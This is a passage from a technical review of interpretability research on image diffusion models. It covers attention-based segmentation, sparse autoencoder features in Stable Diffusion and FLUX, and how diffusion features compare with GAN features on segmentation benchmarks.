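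Che and Nguyen (2025), in *FA-Seg*, spread a class's cross-attention scores with a matrix multiplication. The scores form a list c of 4,096 numbers, one per position on a 64 × 64 grid, and the self-attention weights form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix S. The product S·c gives each position a weighted average of the scores at the positions it attends to. Suppose "horse" scores 0.9 at the head and 0.1 at a leg. If the leg's self-attention weights are 0.6 for the head and 0.4 for itself, its new score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

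FA-Seg segments photographs using a fast version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that can convert a photograph to noise and back in two steps. The prompt is an automatic caption followed by a list of candidate classes, so one run gives the maps of all classes. After the spreading, each pixel gets the class with the highest score, or "background" if that score is below a threshold.

| FA-Seg version | PASCAL VOC | Pascal Context | COCO-Object |
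|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 64.0% | 31.3% | 36.2% |
| Without self-attention spreading | 39.6% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Complete method, given the classes that are really present | 69.7% | 45.1% | 38.8% |

The best results require both kinds of map. Removing the spreading lowered the mIoU by 15.1 points on average, far more than removing any other component. A version of DiffSeg that names its segments, also included in the comparison, scored only 16.7% on Pascal Context.

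FA-Seg's results also depend on its class list, which comes from an image captioner and a classifier because Stable Diffusion produces active maps even for classes that are absent from the image. With the correct list, the mIoU on Pascal Context rises by almost 14 points. A large share of the errors there therefore comes from the list rather than the diffusion model's activations, and part of the success on any benchmark is due to the captioner and classifier. For each benchmark, Che and Nguyen also report the best score among the background thresholds they tried. On VOC, the mIoU ranged from 58.6% to 64.0% for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.65.

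These choices make it risky to compare scores between papers. DiffSegmenter, which also spreads cross-attention through self-attention, scores 60.1% on VOC in Che and Nguyen's comparison, but Chakraborty and colleagues got 33.4% when they reproduced it on the same benchmark.

### Do better generators give better masks?

*Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods don't produce better masks when they use models that generate better images. One would expect better masks if a model has to represent where things are in order to draw them. Nearly all of those methods had used Stable Diffusion v1.5 or v2.1. The paper tests the stronger models SDXL, PixArt-Sigma (a diffusion transformer) and FLUX, and traces the disappointing results to two steps between the raw attention maps and the mask.

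Researchers had set layer weights by hand to combine the attention maps of Stable Diffusion v1.5, but this is impractical for larger models. Meng and colleagues compute the weights instead. A head gets more weight at a pixel if its contribution to the layer's output is similar to the whole output. A layer gets more weight if its self-attention maps resemble the similarities between activations at one well-chosen place in the network.

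The other step corrects for the softmax, which makes the weights of all tokens at a position sum to 1. The marker for the start or end of the sentence usually has most of the weight. If the scores before the softmax at one pixel are 2 for "cat", 1 for "grass" and 3 for the start marker, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If only the start marker's score differs at another pixel, and is 2, "cat" rises to 0.42 and "grass" to 0.16. Both maps change, although neither word matches the image any better. Meng and colleagues therefore drop the markers and the words without content, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the example, "cat" then has a weight of 0.73 at both pixels.

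The mIoU with a plain average of all layers and with the complete method was as follows.

| Model | VOC, plain average | VOC, complete method | ADE20K, plain average | ADE20K, complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 44.3% | 60.7% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| SDXL | 51.1% | 65.6% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 45.2% | 63.6% | 19.1% | 23.8% |
| FLUX | 55.7% | 70.7% | 24.5% | 29.3% |

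These numbers support a narrower claim than the paper makes. With plain averaging, all three stronger models already beat Stable Diffusion v1.5, including on the other three benchmarks. With hand-tuned layer weights, v1.5 reaches 51.1% on VOC and 21.0% on ADE20K. Against that version, SDXL and PixArt-Sigma lose their lead on some benchmarks, but FLUX stays ahead. The failure to scale therefore comes mostly from hand-tuned settings not carrying over to new architectures. The complete method also doesn't widen the gap between the weakest and the strongest model, which on VOC is 11.4 points with plain averaging and 10.0 with the complete method.

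The noise level made little difference to the mIoU of Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pascal Context, which stayed between 39.7% and 40.4% for t = 50, 100, 150 and 200. All four noise levels are low, so this result doesn't contradict the shift from parts to objects over the full range.

Like Che and Nguyen, Meng and colleagues get the class list from another network, in their case GPT-4o. After the rescaling, they stretch each word's map to run from 0 to 1. Even the map of a word for something absent from the photograph then reaches 1 somewhere, and those pixels may be labeled with that word.

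### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers. Their attention layers process image tokens (the patches) and text tokens together. With N image tokens and M text tokens, the attention matrix A has the shape (N + M) × (N + M). Its N × M block, with queries from the image tokens and keys from the text tokens, serves as the cross-attention map. Each image token's weights are spread over both text and image tokens, so its weights on the text tokens alone no longer sum to 1.

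Researchers have read masks from these layers in two ways. Seg4Diff, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, uses the weights in the N × M block and identifies layers that give especially good masks. ConceptAttention, a 2025 method by Helbling and colleagues, instead uses the vectors that the attention layer outputs. It takes the dot product between the output at each image position and an output vector for a concept word, such as "dog", so it is a linear readout whose direction comes from the text. The paper's central claim is that these maps are sharper than cross-attention maps.

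Chakraborty and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, although not on the same diffusion model. They also added their own refinement step, MAVISEG, which averages the maps over three noise levels, adds a second score for each class and then spreads the scores between positions with similar activations. The second score is the similarity to the average activation vector of the positions that best match the class in 300 unlabelled images.

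| Method | Model | VOC | Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff-27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 5.9% | 12.8% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 52.7% | 44.6% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| ConceptAttention with MAVISEG | FLUX | 57.4% | 50.6% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 33.2% | 35.7% |
| Seg4Diff | Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.7% | 48.4% | 35.0% | 26.0% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
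| Seg4Diff with MAVISEG | Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.2% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 33.8% |

ConceptAttention scores far higher than DAAM, but DAAM ran on an older kind of model, and its maps were never meant for choosing between classes. Seg4Diff is a better comparison because it also reads attention weights from a diffusion transformer. It scores higher than ConceptAttention on Context, ADE20K and Cityscapes, lower on VOC, and within about 1.5 points on the other two benchmarks. Seg4Diff's mean average precision is higher on all six.

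Meng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their plain average of FLUX's attention weights scored higher than ConceptAttention on all five benchmarks that the two studies share, for example 48.4% against 44.6% on Context. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o supplied their method with the objects to look for, and the scores probably include self-attention spreading. Still, these figures give no reason to think that output vectors are generally better than attention weights. A proper test would apply both readouts to the same layers of one model, with the same class list and no refinement.

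MAVISEG raised the mIoU of both methods on every benchmark, by 4.0 points on average for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for Seg4Diff. Spreading the scores was the most useful step. On VOC, this step alone raised ConceptAttention from 52.7% to 56.4%, while the appearance score alone lowered it to 51.8%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that diffusion transformers contain more information about concepts than earlier methods extracted. That seems right for decodability in the broad sense, but the refined score at one position draws on many other positions, so it can't establish that the concept is linearly decodable at each position.

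Seg4Diff also reports that the gains are largest where the original maps are weakest. This holds between layers of FLUX but not between benchmarks. The method gained most on VOC and Context, where it was already strongest, and least on ADE20K.

### Layers and heads as candidate units

A layer or head that consistently outlined one kind of object would localize that concept, even if no single channel did. Layers clearly differ in how useful their maps are. FA-Seg gives the 16 × 16 cross-attention maps 70% of the weight and the 64 × 64 maps none, and using the 16 × 16 maps alone lowers the score by only 1.7 points on average. In FLUX, Chakraborty and colleagues read ConceptAttention maps from blocks 10 to 18 one at a time, and the mIoU varied sharply between neighbouring blocks. These differences concern how well a layer separates objects in general, and don't show that one layer specializes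 in horses and another in cars.

There is less evidence on individual attention heads. Tian and colleagues averaged the eight self-attention heads because the heads' maps were very similar. Cross-attention heads appear to differ more, and Meng and colleagues show examples in which heads focus on distinct aspects of an image. Their weighting of heads, used alone, raised the mIoU on VOC by 0.5 points for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and by 5.0 points for SDXL. The weights vary from pixel to pixel, so a high weight at some pixels doesn't give a head a label.

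*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes head relevance vectors, a way to label attention heads. While the model generates random images, the procedure draws one word for each visual concept in a list and computes how much attention each head gives to that word. Each concept gets a vector with one entry per head, which records how strongly that head responds to the concept. The calculation uses no masks, so a head could respond strongly to "horse" without outlining the horse.

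Bau and colleagues' dissection method doesn't apply directly to attention heads, because a head has no single activation map. A cross-attention head has one map for every word in the prompt, and a self-attention head has one for every position. One could instead score each cross-attention head separately for each word, for example by thresholding its map for "horse" and computing the IoU with horse masks. A head that scored well only for "horse" would be a horse detector, while one that scored well for every word would be a general mechanism for linking words to places. The IoU scores for DAAM, FA-Seg and the other methods above come from combining many heads, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

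## Labelling single units and sparse features in diffusion models

Attention maps combine many channels and heads, so they can't show whether any single unit stands for a concept. Dissecting the raw channels of the denoising U-Net at a fixed noise level could show this, but no published study appears to have counted how many channels match a concept.

Counts of units that match labelled concepts are easy to find for other networks. The Network Dissection pages of MIT CSAIL list a convolutional layer in which 102 of 256 units pass the threshold of 0.04 and cover 64 concepts, with at least six units for grass. In GAN generators, Bau and colleagues found 31 table units in one layer of 512 and 65 sofa units in another. The closest study of a U-Net is *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019), which applied dissection to a network that segments tumours and found filters that specialize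 in separate concepts. That network was trained on tumour masks, so the result is weak evidence about a network trained only to predict noise.

The gap has several likely causes. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) write in *TIDE* that research on the internals of diffusion models lags significantly behind similar research on GANs, largely because diffusion models work at many noise levels. *DreamReader* (2026) describes the existing methods as fragmented and specific to particular architectures. Timing probably matters too, because by the time researchers turned to the internals of diffusion models, many of them were training a second network to find features that are easier to label, instead of starting from a network's own units.

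### Sparse autoencoders

That second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the activations at one image position and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. The motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used this version:

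z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x holds the activations of 1,280 channels at one position, and z holds the strengths of 5,120 features.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned vector b and computes one weighted sum per feature. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero.
2. The top-k rule keeps the k largest values, here 10 or 20, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's own vector, a column of W_dec, adds up the results and adds b back. This gives x̂, the reconstruction.

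Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂, without using labels or masks. Some features tend to stop activating during training, so Tinaz and colleagues add a second loss term that trains the features that have been inactive longest to help reconstruct the remaining error.

An SAE can separate the concepts that the four mixed units combine in the earlier Hadamard example. On the pixels of concept A, the units' activations are (½, ½, ½, ½). Suppose the SAE has four features, k = 1 and b = 0, and each feature's encoder weights equal the units' activations for one concept. On a pixel of A, the first feature gets 4 × ½ × ½ = 1 and the other three get 0, because the four sets of weights are at right angles. The decoder multiplies the 1 by (½, ½, ½, ½) and recovers the activations exactly. Each feature's map has an IoU of 1.0 with its concept, although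 no mixed unit had an IoU above 0.5.

A sparse feature has a value at every position, so its activation map can be compared with masks, just as a unit's can. A good match is evidence that the concept is linearly decodable, or nearly so. The decoding may not be exactly linear because the top-k rule can remove a feature when others at the same position are stronger. The match isn't evidence that the concept is aligned with a single unit, since a feature can read any number of channels.

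An SAE is trained without the masks, so it can't fit them as a linear probe can. But each label can be matched against 5,120 SAE features, compared with 1,280 units in the layer, so some matches will be better just because there are more candidates.

### Matching features to masks in Stable Diffusion

Tinaz and colleagues' study is the closest match to dissection in a diffusion model. They recorded what three cross-attention transformer blocks in Stable Diffusion v1.4 add to the activations (output minus input). One block is at the bottleneck and works on an 8 × 8 grid. The other two are the nearest ones before and after it, and work on 16 × 16 grids. The researchers collected activations for 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps, and trained a separate SAE for every combination of block and step.

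To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 other prompts. One pretrained model named the objects in each image, a second located them, and a third, SAM, outlined them. They then compared each feature's activation map with the resulting masks.

| | Network Dissection | Tinaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component that gets the label | Channel | SAE feature |
| Active positions | The top 0.5% of the unit's values over all images | Values above 0.1 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1 |
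| IoU needed | More than 0.04 | More than 0.5 |
| IoU computed over | All images together | Apparently each image separately |
| Result | The best-matching concept | A list of every object that passed |

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.04 aren't comparable if Tinaz and colleagues scored each image separately. Suppose a feature covers a dog in one image and unrelated things in a thousand others. "Dog" would go on its list, but its IoU with "dog" over all the images together would be close to zero. The rescaling also makes the 0.5 threshold easier to pass if it sets the peak of every map to 1.

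The 0.1 cut-off is less lenient than it seems, because the top-k rule has already removed most values. With k = 20 and 5,120 features, the average feature is active at no more than 0.4% of positions, close to the 0.5% used in Network Dissection.

The example lists are fairly coherent. One feature's list includes "field", "pasture", "football field", "backyard" and "golf course", all expanses of grass, and another's contains only "tree". Tinaz and colleagues also measured coherence with Word2Vec, which represents words with related meanings as similar vectors. The similarity of the names within a list to their average rose from 0.588 at the first denoising step to 0.664 at the last, while the similarity between different features' lists fell from 0.433 to 0.344. The features seem to become somewhat more specific as the image takes shape, though these changes are small compared with the spread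 between features, about 0.17.

However, Tinaz and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,120 features received a label, so their study lacks the count that dissection provides for GANs. The features also capture only part of the blocks' activations. When the network received the prompt, the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for between 37% and 65% of the variance, depending on the block, the step and k.

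### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used the labelled features to predict where the objects named in a prompt would appear in the finished image. At each position, they combined the Word2Vec vectors of the most active features' labels, and marked the position if the result was similar enough to the vector of a given noun. They tested this method on 5,000 new prompts.

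At the first denoising step, the bottleneck's features predicted the masks of the finished image with an IoU of about 0.26, even though the network had received only noise and its estimate of the final image showed nothing recognizable. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off. The decoder block gave the best masks overall and the bottleneck the worst, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to the bottleneck's coarse grid, where each position covers 64 × 64 pixels of the image.

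The score of 0.26 is hard to judge because Tinaz and colleagues describe no trivial baseline. In the DAAM test on images from COCO captions, marking the whole image as the object scored 21.1%. That test used different images and nouns, but a predictor that ignores location could plausibly score close to 0.26 here. The later scores may be too low, since Tinaz and colleagues judged that their masks at the last step were often more accurate than the reference masks.

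These scores also don't measure single features, because each mask combines many features through their word vectors. The labels become finer over time in at least one example. The predicted masks for "church" are similar at the middle and last steps, but the last one leaves out the doors and windows, where features with more specific labels seem to have taken over.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) supports the claim that activations contain details of the final image early in generation. Its method, DAO, uses a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the examples shown, DAO answers correctly about details that are still blurred or invisible in the image decoded at step 6. Its accuracy drops sharply without activations or with activations from another image, so it doesn't just guess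 from the prompt. However, a language model is a powerful nonlinear decoder, so this result shows only that the information can be decoded.

### Placing objects and changing style

Editing the early features gives better evidence that they matter. Tinaz and colleagues tried to make an object appear in one quadrant of the picture, for example a dog at the top left.

1. Find all features whose list includes the object's name.
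2. Inside the chosen quadrant, add these features' decoder vectors to the bottleneck's activations, scaled by a strength that depends on how active the features are at each position.
3. Outside the quadrant, subtract the same vectors.
4. Let the generation continue, locate the object with CLIPSeg and count a success if the centre of the object lies in the chosen quadrant.

They did this for ten common objects, including "bee", "car" and "banana", and for all four quadrants. They also tried to change an image's style by adding a single feature's vector at every position. For this they used features that activated most strongly on cartoons, beach scenes or paintings, and tested them on 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the concept.

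| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

Guessing the quadrant at random would give 25%, so early edits clearly control the layout and final edits don't control it at all. Tinaz and colleagues call the middle-stage result comparable to chance, although 35% is somewhat higher. One middle-stage edit meant to place a book in the top left quadrant turned a teacup there into a book and left the scene's large book where it was.

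The style results need more caution. Any increase in similarity, however small, counts as a success, so a random change would probably succeed in a good share of cases. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage and only 0.006 to 0.007 in the other two. The early stage's high success rate is also misleading because those edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style. In the middle stage, a single feature did change the style without changing the layout.

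The placement edits needed a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, compared with 400 in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the skip connections carry information around the edited bottleneck. They add that the model also runs without the prompt at every step, and this second run can weaken the edit.

Like the probe edits by Chen and colleagues, these experiments show that later computation depends on the edited directions, but they don't show that a few channels would be enough. Even among the features, placement involved groups rather than single ones.

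### Duplicates and features that match nothing

Tinaz and colleagues also inspected the activation maps of the most active features by eye. Most features are active in one region with a consistent meaning, such as a pavement, a face or a hat, so their maps look like segmentation masks. But several features often cover the same region, such as the food in a bowl in one example. Tinaz and colleagues suggest these features describe different aspects of the region, such as "food" and "round". The groups of sofa and table units in GAN generators may have a similar explanation.

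A second group of features is active almost evenly over the whole image, possibly because they encode its style or setting. Object masks cannot label them properly, and an object that fills the image could easily give such a feature a misleading label.

A third group has no recognizable meaning. These features are active only in a certain corner or along a certain edge, whatever the picture shows, and the images that activate them most strongly usually have nothing visible in common. They occur at both the first and last denoising steps. Tinaz and colleagues think the training procedure produces them. The SAE uses k features at every position, and where fewer than k are meaningful, the rest may serve only to reduce the reconstruction error. If so, these features reflect the SAE more than the diffusion model. They are not good evidence that Stable Diffusion has a "top-left corner" concept.

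### Feed-forward neurons against learned features

None of these results compares a diffusion model's own units with learned features. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They used FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of the FLUX transformer that can generate an image in one step. They trained an SAE with 64,000 features and k = 64 on the activations at layer 18, about halfway through the network by parameter count, and compared its features with neurons in feed-forward layers.

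Interpretability was scored with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead of masks. For each neuron or feature, Gemini was given the images that activate it most, with the active positions painted blue, and wrote a description of their common pattern. It then rated from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted single images marked in the same way. It was prompted to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low ratings.

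The neurons were generally less interpretable than the SAE features, but several scored extremely high. According to Shabalin and colleagues, these neurons are active on contiguous areas of the image with a fixed meaning and probably influence what the model generates. This is the best evidence so far that some single units in a diffusion model represent single concepts. They would probably also count as detectors in a dissection. But Shabalin and colleagues show the scores only as a histogram and don't report the share of neurons that pass a given standard.

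The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The score doesn't measure how closely the active area matches an object. Shabalin and colleagues tested a second kind of dictionary, ITDA, whose entries are activation vectors taken directly from the data. It scored about as well as the SAE. By eye, though, its features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, and the SAE's features for concrete objects such as hats and faces.
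- The SAE features come from the main stream of activations, which every layer reads and adds to, and the neurons come from inside a feed-forward layer. Part of the difference may be due to the place instead of the method.
- The SAE and the ratings concern single-step generation, which starts from pure noise. Neurons might be more or less interpretable at lower noise levels.

Training an SAE on FLUX is also more difficult than on a U-Net. Without normalization, more than 99% of the features never activated, leaving fewer than 1,000. A few channels account for most of the variance in the main stream, which fits the earlier observation that some channels of diffusion transformers have huge values everywhere. Shabalin and colleagues are puzzled that this variance aligns with individual channels. They suggest that the channels might encode CLIP's embedding of the image, the noise in the compressed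 image or the position, in which case they would be unusual without being object detectors.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) compared what neurons and SAE features can do. They trained SAEs on four transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Each SAE had 5,120 features, while each block has 51,200 feed-forward neurons across its ten layers. The comparison starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig".

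1. Generate both images from the same starting noise and segment the pig and the bunny with SAM2.
2. Rank the features by how much more active they are, on average, inside the pig's mask than inside the bunny's.
3. Generate the bunny image again, adding the strongest pig features and subtracting the strongest bunny features.
4. Measure how similar the result is to the pig prompt and how much the image has changed overall.
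5. Repeat with neurons in place of features.

For the same amount of overall change, the SAE features brought the image closer to the requested one in every category of edit except deleting an object. Each of the nine categories had 20 to 47 pairs of prompts. Copying all the activations inside the mask without an SAE was also highly effective, and the results of the SAE edits became more similar to those of this method as the number of features increased. This is expected because a sum of enough features approximates the activations themselves.

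Surkov and colleagues often transfer many features at once, such as 160, so their results are better evidence about sets of features than about single ones. They use the masks to select features, not to label them. Their ranking also ignores activity outside the mask, so a feature active over the whole image could rank high, whereas IoU would penalize it.

The study also gives evidence on whether a label at one noise level holds at another. The SAEs were trained only on single-step generation, but they still explained much of the variance in the four-step process and in ordinary SDXL with 20 steps. After the beginning, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next. This suggests that many features keep their meaning over much of the process, though small changes between steps can add up, and the study doesn't compare the first step with the last. Tinaz and colleagues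 trained a separate SAE for each step, so their features aren't directly comparable across steps. For the style edits, they matched features from different steps by the similarity of their labels' Word2Vec vectors.

### Features judged by images, classes or attributes

Other researchers have interpreted single SAE features without masks, sometimes because they discarded the spatial positions. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) averaged the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.5 over all positions of an image before training an SAE with k = 32. Each feature then has one value per image, which can show that an image contains a Samoyed but not where the dog is.

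Kim and colleagues measured how consistently a feature responds to one class by taking the ten images that activate it most and computing the standard deviation of their class labels. This measure is crude because it depends on how the classes are numbered. A feature that responds to classes 3 and 4 looks purer than one that responds to classes 3 and 30, although both respond to two classes. They also asked GPT-4o how specific the common pattern in such images was. On photographs of pets, it chose "fine-grained" for 25% of the bottleneck's features and 47% of those from a later decoder block, where many features responded to particular breeds. On Caltech-101, whose classes are as different as ships and elephants, the bottleneck had the purer features. A count of interpretable features therefore depends on whether the list of concepts is as specific as the concepts the layer's features respond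 to.

In *TIDE*, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. They adapted each SAE to the noise level by scaling and shifting the activations. To find the features for a concept, they chose 1,000 images that contain it and averaged the activations over positions, so this search doesn't use the concept's location.

They report a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the original and reconstructed activations, and conclude that diffusion models learn concepts at several levels, from 3D structure to object classes. But the SAEs in that test had a sparsity of 5%. If this is the share of features active at a position, about 3,700 of the 73,728 features are active there, compared with 10 or 20 in Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs. A reconstruction from thousands of features can be very accurate even if no single feature has a clear meaning.

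*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used supervision to connect features with concepts. The researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the 512 bottleneck channels of a diffusion model for faces. For each attribute, such as smiling, they learned a linear map from the features to a change in the activations that would give the generated face the attribute, as judged by CLIP. They ranked the features by their weights in this map and trained a linear classifier on the top few to predict whether a real face has the attribute. Half the faces had the attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

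| Attribute | Best feature alone | Best 4 features | Best 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

He and colleagues write that 16 features give an accuracy above 93% for every attribute, but their figures show this for only two of the five. The best single feature is right about two-thirds of the time, except for beards, where it does better. Even in a dictionary with 128 times as many features as channels, these attributes are spread over several features. They report no result for the best single channel, so the table doesn't show how much the SAE helped.

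Editing the single best feature nevertheless changed the target attribute more precisely than five other editing methods did. For smiling, the ratio of intended to unintended changes was 4.47, against 3.36 for the next best method, although scores varied widely over the 32 test images. Editing more features lowered the precision, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the top feature is semantically pure.

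That conclusion goes too far, since the same feature identifies smiling faces with an accuracy of only 67.1%. The edit also replaces the feature's decoder vector with the corresponding column of the linear map, which He and colleagues had trained specifically to add the attribute. The feature only controls where and how strongly the edit applies this column. A precise edit therefore shows only that the map contains a good direction for smiling.

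### Removing parts of the model

Ablation studies instead remove components and check which concepts disappear. ConceptPrune erases an unwanted concept from a diffusion model by pruning weights in its feed-forward layers. CAD estimates how much each component contributes to a concept. Both suggest that the feed-forward parts separate concepts fairly well. CAD finds the other modules highly entangled, with the same components contributing to many concepts.

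Research on teaching a model new subjects has similar findings about cross-attention. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) selects the "neurons" that respond to a concept in the layers that compute keys and values from the prompt. It reports a large overlap between the neurons selected for different prompts. The method therefore uses a varied set of prompts to identify general neurons and excludes them from the concept neurons.

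The term "concept neuron" can be misleading here, because the concept neurons in *Cones* (2023) are parameters of the key and value layers. For a given subject, *Cones* selects parameters that make the model generate that subject when their absolute values are scaled down. A parameter is a weight between two units, so unlike a channel, it has no activation map to compare with a mask. A diffusion model can therefore have "concept neurons" in this sense even if dissection would label none of its channels.

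## GAN and diffusion features compared on the same data

A fair comparison of GANs and diffusion models needs the same kind of images, the same classes and the same classifier. Baranchuk and colleagues came close to this when they tested their diffusion method against several GAN methods on bedrooms, faces, cats and horses. The strongest GAN method was DatasetGAN, which produces a large labelled dataset from a few annotated images.

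### DatasetGAN and DatasetDDPM

Because a GAN generator cannot take in photographs, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021), in *DatasetGAN*, trained classifiers on generated images and used a separate network to carry the labels over to photographs. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a few images with StyleGAN and draw masks for them by hand. Zhang and colleagues used 16 faces, 30 cats and 40 bedrooms.
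2. Enlarge the activation maps of all layers to the size of the image, which gives each pixel 5,056 numbers, and train ten small classifiers to predict the pixel's class.
3. Generate about 10,000 more images, let the classifiers vote on every pixel, and discard the 10% of images on which they disagree most.
4. Train an ordinary segmentation network, DeepLab-V3, on the generated images and their masks, and apply it to photographs.

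Annotating one dataset by hand took about five hours, compared with an estimated 3,200 hours for labelling 10,000 images. DatasetGAN with 25 labelled cars reached an mIoU of 55.7% on car photographs from PASCAL. The same segmentation network reached 54.3% when trained on 2,600 labelled photographs from another collection.

Baranchuk and colleagues took their pixel classifiers from step 2, repeated the whole method with StyleGAN2, and built DatasetDDPM, which follows the same four steps with a diffusion model instead of the GAN. The table gives mIoU on photographs in per cent. In the last three rows, the pixel classifiers label the test photograph directly from its diffusion activations, without a separate segmentation network. The standard deviations over five data splits range from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

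| Method | Bedroom-28 | FFHQ-34 (faces) | Cat-15 | Horse-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| GAN encoder | 22.4 | 53.9 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| DatasetDDPM | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Diffusion classifiers, labelled GAN images | 43.3 | not reported | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| Diffusion classifiers, labelled diffusion images | 48.7 | not reported | 47.9 | 62.4 |
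| Diffusion classifiers, labelled photographs | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

DatasetDDPM beats DatasetGAN by 11 to 17 points on bedrooms, cats and horses, and the two score about the same on faces. Generating more images doesn't help DatasetGAN much: on bedrooms, it scores 30.6% with 10,000 generated images and 31.3% with 50,000.

### Are diffusion features richer?

DatasetDDPM's lead over DatasetGAN could come from better features or from more realistic training images. To separate the two, Baranchuk and colleagues trained their diffusion classifiers on annotated GAN images, as DatasetGAN does. The classifiers still beat DatasetGAN on all three datasets tested, and they conclude that diffusion models provide "more semantically-valuable pixel-wise representations".

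The rows of the table allow a finer check, because DatasetDDPM's lead over DatasetGAN is the sum of three differences.

| Change | Bedrooms | Cats | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DatasetGAN to diffusion classifiers trained on GAN images | +12.0 | +4.6 | +14.6 |
| From GAN images to diffusion images as training material | +5.4 | +6.8 | +2.4 |
| From diffusion classifiers to a separate segmentation network | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
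| DatasetDDPM's total lead | +16.6 | +11.1 | +15.4 |

For cats, the better training images account for more of the lead than the switch away from DatasetGAN does. For bedrooms and horses, most of the lead comes from the switch, but the switch changes more than the features. DatasetGAN segments test photographs with DeepLab-V3, trained on thousands of generated images, and never uses GAN activations on the photographs themselves. A low score could therefore reflect poor GAN features or DeepLab-V3's poor transfer from GAN images to photographs.

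Using a separate network lowers the score by at most 1.6 points when the network learns from diffusion images, but may lower it far more when the network learns from less realistic GAN images. The score need not drop if the network learns from photographs. In *DreamTeacher*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-101 image network to reproduce a diffusion model's activations for photographs, along with the labels that a classifier predicted from those activations. After training on the few annotated masks, the network scored 49.9% on bedrooms, 59.4% on faces, 56.7% on cats and 65.9% on horses, slightly above the diffusion classifiers. This suggests that the generated images are the weak step in DatasetGAN.

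A simple test would be to measure how well DatasetGAN's classifiers label GAN images they were not trained on. If they did well, the GAN features would be good and the loss in performance would come from DeepLab-V3. The test would need hand-drawn masks for only a few dozen more generated images, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Baranchuk and colleagues report this score.

Image quality may also explain the tie on faces. When Zhang and colleagues annotated real and generated images, they found 58 parts in the average GAN face and 55 in the average real one. The average GAN bedroom contained only 37.8 recognizable objects, against 47.8 in a real bedroom, and GAN cats also had fewer parts than real cats. The GAN methods do best where the GAN's images are most realistic. But faces are a weak test, because FFHQ photographs are cropped so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same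 place, and a classifier can predict a lot from position alone. All the face scores lie between 51.7% and 59.1%, while the bedroom scores run from 13.9% to 49.4%. The experiment with diffusion classifiers trained on GAN images would be the most informative here, but it has no result for faces.

The diffusion classifiers had other advantages. They take 8,448 numbers per pixel as input, compared with 5,056 in Zhang and colleagues' version of DatasetGAN. The diffusion features come from blocks and noise levels that had done well in an earlier test, whereas DatasetGAN uses all the layers. The diffusion network is also far larger than a StyleGAN2 generator, with 554 million parameters according to Li and colleagues.

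The claim that diffusion features are richer is therefore plausible for bedrooms and horses, weaker for cats, and untested for faces. It also concerns only how well labels can be decoded from the features, so a GAN could score lower throughout the table and still represent more of its concepts in single channels.

### Reading photographs through a GAN

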